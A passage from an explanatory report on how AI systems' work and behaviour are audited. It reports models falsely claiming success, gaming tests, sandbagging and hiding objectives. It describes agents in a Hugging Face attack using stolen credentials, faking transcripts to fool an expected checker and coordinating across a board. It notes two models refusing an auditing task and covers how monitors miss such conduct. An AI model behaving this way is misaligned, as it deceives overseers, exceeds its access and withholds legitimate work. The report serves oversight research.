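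He also proposes varying the quality of the feedback. Suppose developers train three copies of a system, using graders who spend five minutes on each answer for the first, an hour for the second and a day for the third. A panel then spends a week checking each answer the copies give to new questions. If all three copies are right about 85% of the time, the limits of the feedback have had little effect. If their scores rise with grading time, from 60% to 75% to 85%, the copies are probably learning the graders' mistakes, and the developers should expect errors on questions that even a week is not enough to check.

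This is better evidence than one step up the ladder because it shows how quickly reliability falls as supervision gets worse. It still requires a panel that is usually right. Greenblatt says that in philosophy and similar fields, people cannot get a highly accurate answer just by spending more effort. Unpublished research could provide some test questions, but its conclusions may also be wrong. Greenblatt expects such tests to help developers improve their systems but not to provide high assurance, and even that assumes developers have dealt with scheming by other means.

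Joshua Clymer, who led the GENIES study, makes a related proposal in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025). Graders would reward AI agents for good reasoning, such as changing their minds when the evidence changes and identifying the important uncertainties. The graders would use questions on which they have no strong opinions, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment, so that they don't reward agents for agreeing with their views. Developers could then test the agents by withholding everything written after 2020 and checking whether the agents make better forecasts than people and discover the main research findings of the following years.

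An agent that rediscovered many of those findings would show an ability that few exams can test. Rediscovery is also much stronger evidence than agreement with experts, because the experts did not have the answers in 2020 either. As in pastcasting, developers would have to prevent leaks and count the wrong conclusions as well as the right ones.

Clymer accepts that ability alone does not make an agent reliable. An agent might work out the effects of a minimum wage better than any economist and then tell politicians what they want to hear. Developers could catch this by testing the agent on questions with known answers, but it might behave differently when nobody could check. Clymer's case therefore depends on the agents not being "egregiously misaligned", meaning that they mostly try to do their job, as human researchers do. One critic replied that any agent will appear to be trying if its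 training rewards that appearance. Another warned that an agent may be able to tell original research from a test, unless developers restrict its knowledge so much that it becomes less useful.

### Systems that oversell their work

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Greenblatt also describes giving current systems work that was hard to check. He writes that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often left large tasks unfinished, claimed to have completed them and played down the problems. On very difficult tasks, they quite often cheated without making it clear. In one small project, he asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published experiment and test some further ideas. It often skipped substantial parts without mentioning this in its report. When he asked these systems directly whether they had followed all the instructions, they typically admitted at once that they had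 not.

These observations come mostly from one expert's use of two models, along with impressions from other people. Greenblatt gives no failure rate and had no comparison group. He says his tasks were unusually difficult and his agents ran for a long time without supervision, which makes such behaviour more common. In many cases he could not tell to what extent the system was unable to do the work. The report is good evidence that the behaviour happens, but weak evidence of how often it happens in ordinary use.

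Bowkis and colleagues cite more systematic figures from the models' developers. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. Impossible tasks make dishonesty easy to count, because every claim of success is false. But the rates are weak evidence about tasks that a system can partly complete, where an exaggerated report is much harder to recognise.

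If Greenblatt's impression is right, AI systems' work is improving faster in appearance than in quality, especially where it is hard to check. A developer could test this by having specialists thoroughly examine work that takes an hour, a day or a month to check, then comparing their findings with each system's own account. This would show whether systems exaggerate more when their work is harder to check.

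Greenblatt thinks there is about a 70% chance that within a year developers will greatly reduce the problem on tasks like his, relative to what the systems can do by then. He expects it to persist where experts disagree and checking takes nearly as much work as doing the task. Asking a separate copy of the model to review the work helped, but the reviewer believed some reports of things the system had not achieved. This occasionally happened even when he had told the reviewer to look for the exact kind of cheating involved.

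## Audits by people and by other AI systems

An auditor can choose each test case based on what the system did on the last one, and may also read records of the system's work or examine its internal activity. Auditors look for faults that nobody has listed, whereas a benchmark uses the same questions for every system and so can reveal only the kinds of fault its makers thought to test for.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to give only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and to behave normally with everyone else. A benchmark would probably miss this bias. An AI investigator that could only chat with the model rarely noticed it. Another investigator had a tool that made the model write the user's messages as well as its own, and many of the users the model invented claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the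 model treated users from different AI companies. With this tool, it identified the bias in 29 of 32 runs.

### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose a system has a 20% chance of having a serious fault, and an auditor finds such faults 75% of the time and never reports one that isn't there. Of 100 such systems, 20 have a serious fault. The auditor catches 15 of these and passes the remaining 85 systems, 5 of which are faulty, so about 6% of the systems that pass have a serious fault.

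If the auditor's recall is only 25%, 15 faulty systems pass along with the 80 sound ones, and the chance of a fault after a clean audit is about 16%, only slightly below the 20% before the audit. If nobody knows the recall, the chance could be anywhere from 0% to 20%, and a longer audit report does not narrow that range.

Auditors differ greatly in what they find. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 people tried to make generative AI systems fail, with and without help from an AI assistant. The assistant raised their average success rate from 4.0% to 14.2%, but 35 of them found no failures with or without it. A developer who had hired one of those 35 would have received a report of no failures, probably because the auditor had missed them.

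### Two ways to estimate recall

A developer can test an auditor by planting errors and counting how many the auditor finds. If the developer plants 40 errors in a body of research and the auditor finds 30, the estimated recall is 75%, with a 95% interval from about 60% to 86%. If the auditor also finds 12 errors that nobody planted, the developer can estimate that there were about 16 such errors and that about 4 remain. This assumes that the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones, but people can plant only the kinds of error they can think of, which are probably also the kinds an auditor would look for.

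In the other method, which needs no planted faults, two auditors work separately and the developer compares their lists. Suppose the first finds 20 faults and the second finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second auditor found half of the faults that the first found, which suggests a recall of 50%. If the second auditor's list of 15 is half of the total, there are about 30 faults. Together the auditors found 25 different faults, so about 5 remain.

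Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by catching and marking some animals and counting how many of them appear in a second catch. The method underestimates the total if both auditors tend to find the same faults. For example, a system might have 20 obvious faults and 40 subtle ones, and each auditor might find 14 of the obvious ones and 2 of the subtle ones. Their lists would then share about 10 faults, and the estimate would be about 26 faults instead of 60. Two copies of one AI model would be a particularly bad choice of auditors for this method because their errors are correlated.

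### Searching for a hidden objective

Researchers have planted faults in whole AI systems by training a model to behave badly and then asking auditors to find out how. Sheshadri and colleagues describe an early test of this kind by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to seek high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring (reward hacking) and to conceal this objective. Three of four human teams found the objective. This is encouraging, but three successes in four attempts to find one fault are consistent with a success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%, and a team cannot repeat the test once it knows the answer.

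Researchers can repeat an audit as often as they like when the investigator is an AI. Sheshadri and colleagues gave versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as inventing citations or agreeing with users who are wrong. They combined two methods of instilling each behaviour with two methods of training the model not to confess it, which produced 56 models. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run it listed ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour.

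| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper that makes the model continue pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| A helper that makes the model write users' messages | 53.2% |
| A helper that chooses the opening words of the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Results from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| A way to push the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

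Some tools made the investigator worse. Models pushed towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time on these. When it was given results from Petri, it asked the model fewer questions of its own and missed behaviours that it usually found by chatting.

Access to the models' internals gave the investigator limited help. On the easiest group of models, it raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with the more effective training against confession, the investigator did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone. Sometimes it had the right evidence but did not recognise what it meant. One tool showed that a model was processing ideas about the format of programming competitions, a strong hint that the model had learned to cheat on programming tests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles.

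The way researchers trained a model affected the success rate at least as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate was 51.3% for models that learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker training against confession, and 22.2% for models that learned from example conversations and had the stronger training. If a system had a 20% chance of a serious fault, an audit that detects 22% of such faults and finds nothing would reduce that chance only to about 16%. The best tool found 86.6% of the behaviours in the easiest group, and an audit with that detection rate would reduce the chance to about 3%. Developers do not know which group a new system with a real fault would resemble.

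Even these figures probably overstate how well the investigator would audit a real system. Every model in AuditBench had a hidden behaviour, and the investigator could make ten guesses about what it was. An auditor of a real system has to decide whether there is any fault at all. The benchmark therefore does not measure how often the investigator would report a fault in a model that had none.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test to hide an ability. One team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged under certain conditions. A second team tried to tell the sandbaggers from the sound models but could not do so reliably. According to the AI Security Institute, the sandbaggers imitated weaker models so closely that their answers gave no obvious sign of sandbagging,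 and prompts designed to make them confess also failed. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity were more promising, although the first team's training could make these give wrong results too.

So the value of seeing a system's internals depends on the kind of fault. In AuditBench, an ingenious enough auditor could usually draw out the hidden behaviour in conversation. But a model that successfully sandbags answers as a weaker model would, so the conversation may contain no sign of it.

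### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

Training a model to have one fault can damage it in other ways, and the damage can make the fault easier or harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) studied this in *How to train your model organism*, using models that answer medical questions. They planted one of three biases in each model: diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, or giving Asian patients low doses. For each of 163 models, an AI auditor saw ten of the model's biased answers, questioned the model and described the bias it suspected.

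The auditor was best at identifying the racial bias and worst at the age bias. When it could only question a model, its success had a correlation of 0.79 with how often the bias appeared in the model's written reasoning. Recall on these models therefore mostly measures how well the auditor finds biases that appear openly in that reasoning. If real biases rarely appear there, the auditor would probably miss more of them.

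The side effects of training distorted the results in different directions. Models with the racial bias showed more signs of it when they had kept more of their medical knowledge, while models with the gender bias showed fewer signs when they had kept more of their general conversational ability. An auditor who tested only on damaged models could therefore overestimate recall for one bias and underestimate it for another. Wang and colleagues recommend training methods that keep the model close to the original, which should make the planted faults more realistic. But they found only correlations, so they cannot say how much a better training method would change an auditor's recall.

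### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given the agents cybersecurity tasks, some of which were accidentally impossible, and the agents were looking for ways to cheat the program that scored them. Two staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI trying to work out what the agents had done and why. METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is the most detailed public example of AI systems auditing other AI systems.

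The agents had left more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that they were not supposed to have. The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). If the transcripts averaged only one million tokens, a person reading 300 tokens a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 36 years to read them.

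The investigators gave most of this work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These agents searched the records for patterns, often directing teams of other agents, and picked out short passages for people to read. They wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and used about $400,000 worth of computing. The investigators checked what they could, but the passages were hard to understand out of context and the analyses were hard to follow, so they had to accept many of the agents' conclusions.

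They could check the completeness of the records more rigorously than they could check the analysis. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. They also checked the times they had reconstructed for the actions against 20 exact times that OpenAI had retrieved.

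The analysis agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-looking description. The analysis agent that wrote this up did not make clear that the agent's action was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the episode, suggested that the first may have made it sound too serious.

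One search found 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which an agent had faked the output of its own commands. The investigators knew of several others that it had missed, so its recall was below 100%, but they could not tell from this how far below. A second search by an unrelated method would have helped them estimate it. If the second search had found 80 such transcripts, including 60 of the 96, the overlap would suggest about 128 in all.

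METR could not rule out that the analysis agents had lied. The investigators noticed no lies but were not confident that they would have noticed them. The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the incident, so they were partly investigating copies of themselves. The investigators think a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' mistakes, but they say nobody could have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI.

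### How much AI auditors miss

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested AI auditors on transcripts that METR's human reviewers had labelled. They set each auditor to raise false alarms on 5% of the innocent transcripts. At that setting, the strongest auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. The auditors included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. Two other recent models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused the task.

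A false-alarm rate of 5% causes a lot of work when misconduct is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain sandbagging, and the auditor flags 80 of them along with 495 of the other 9,900. Somebody then has to read 575 transcripts, of which about 14% contain sandbagging, and the auditor has still missed 20 cases. A stricter search would find some of those 20 but also flag many more transcripts that contain none.

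Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are not good enough where it is essential to catch nearly every case, but are very useful for estimating how common misconduct is. The estimate comes from correcting the share of transcripts that the auditor flags:

estimated rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate)/(recall − false-alarm rate)

In the example this is (0.0575 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), or 1%, which is the true rate. But when misconduct is this rare, the estimate is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the auditor's false-alarm rate on new transcripts is 6% and the developer still assumes 5%, the estimate rises to 2.3%. The method works much better when misconduct is common, or when people also check a random sample of the new transcripts.

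The test's examples of sandbagging may also be easier or harder to spot than real ones. Developers typically produce them by telling a model to sabotage its task and then deleting those instructions from its recorded reasoning. A model that sandbagged without being told to might leave different traces.

AI companies already rely on AI auditors for their own agents. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes a study by researchers at the University of Oxford and the organisation SaferAI. OpenAI says that an AI model reviews about 99.9% of its internal coding agents' work, roughly half an hour after the work is done. At Anthropic, people read about thirty summaries a week from a similar system. When a person reviews an agent's code, it comes with the agent's explanation, which reviewers tend to accept. They could avoid this by forming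 a view of the code before reading the explanation.

An auditor that reads one transcript at a time can also miss misconduct that is spread across many. In The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash*, Chetan Arora of Monash University says current monitoring is likely to miss coordination between agents, as well as slow, persistent attempts that never look dramatic. On the message board, agents passed each other stolen credentials and parts of a plan. Many of those steps would look much less serious on their own.

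### Systems that recognise a test

A system that recognises an audit may behave better during it than in ordinary use, which makes the audit less informative even if the auditor would spot every fault that appeared. Suppose a system misbehaves in 5% of the situations that it takes to be real, and an auditor stages 200 situations. If the system took them all to be real, it would almost certainly misbehave at least once. If it had a 90% chance of recognising each one as a test, and behaved well whenever it did, it would have about a 37% chance of getting through all 200 without misbehaving.

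If a new model misbehaves less often in staged tests than its predecessor, it may be better behaved or just better at recognising tests. More capable models would probably improve in both ways, so developers cannot tell the two explanations apart from the trend alone. They can ask a model whether it thinks it is being tested, or check its written reasoning for signs that it does, but a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it.

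The agents in the Hugging Face incident adapted to what they expected a checker to look at. They had worked out how to produce the codes that counted as proof of success, but they believed another model would read their transcripts to see whether they had obtained the codes honestly. They therefore put great effort into faking or deleting parts of the transcripts, although OpenAI had not set up such a check. The fakes METR found were small experiments and easy to recognise, but more skilful fakes would have been harder to find.

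Market Business News' *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* describes a theoretical model by the economists Joshua Gans and Richard Holden, in which more frequent audits deter some violations but encourage this kind of concealment among the remaining violators. The number of violations that auditors find can then fall by a much larger proportion than the number that occur. For instance, discovered violations might fall from 50 to 10 while actual violations fall from 100 to 40. In the model, occasional random audits can deter every violation if the evidence survives, the agent cannot tell which actions auditors will check, and the penalties are large enough.

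Auditors can avoid staging situations by studying records of ordinary use. These records show how a system behaves when doing real work, provided that it cannot alter them. But serious misconduct may be rare in ordinary use, and the situations that worry developers most, such as a chance to do great harm undetected, may not have arisen yet. Auditors can instead alter a model's internal activity so that it acts as though nobody were testing it. The false confessions in AuditBench are a reason for caution, because such changes can also produce behaviour that the unaltered model would never show.

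### Who audits and who pays

An auditor with good recall still has to report what it finds, and the company under audit usually controls the auditor's access and often pays for the work. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, though it accepted free computing. OpenAI set the period covered and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators say they found no important removals beyond those the report mentions. They also acknowledge that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting decisions.

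OpenAI has said that agents were using unauthorised message boards during training from May 2026 and continued to compromise OpenAI's systems after the period ended, but the limits on scope prevented METR from investigating either. METR also did not examine how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to study such causes and accepts that this could take weeks or months.

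Companies have since promised outsiders more access. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that both companies will take in embedded evaluators, who work inside a company and can follow a model's development. Anthropic says its evaluators will have access similar to an employee's. The heads of several leading AI companies also signed an accord at the White House committing them to external auditors. These commitments are voluntary, and California law requires less. According to Help Net Security, the state's SB 53 makes developers of the most advanced models assess and report catastrophic risks from their internal use of the models, which leaves the companies to assess themselves.

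Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. The two companies were already business partners, and Anthropic (2025) had announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on its Claude models. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators has published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is also discussing trials with non-profits that would fund their own work.

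In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl compares paid AI auditors to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans and could go to another agency if they disliked the rating, so many risky packages received the highest grade. Scholl criticizes a proposal for governments to license private auditors and give the AI companies that hire them some protection from lawsuits. The rating agencies also had government approval, and the penalties for bad ratings came years later and were too small to threaten them. An overoptimistic audit of an AI system could likewise go unpunished for years, particularly if the system's fault is hard to see.

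The comparison is strongest where the company can choose its auditor and nobody measures how many faults each auditor finds. A regulator could weaken the incentive by assigning auditors itself, or by testing them on systems with planted faults and publishing the results. A company that hired an auditor that had missed many of the planted faults would then get little credit for a clean report.

Financial independence does not help much if the auditor relies on the same AI model as the company. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) estimates the chance that an auditor's AI agent finds a fault the company missed and that the auditor reports it. The estimate is 8.9% for an outside firm that uses the company's own family of models, and 51.6% for an internal team that uses a different family and has well-authenticated records. These figures are based on assumed rather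 than measured values, and they leave out anything human auditors find themselves. They still suggest that an outside auditor should use a different developer's model where it can. METR's investigators used OpenAI's own models in their work at OpenAI.
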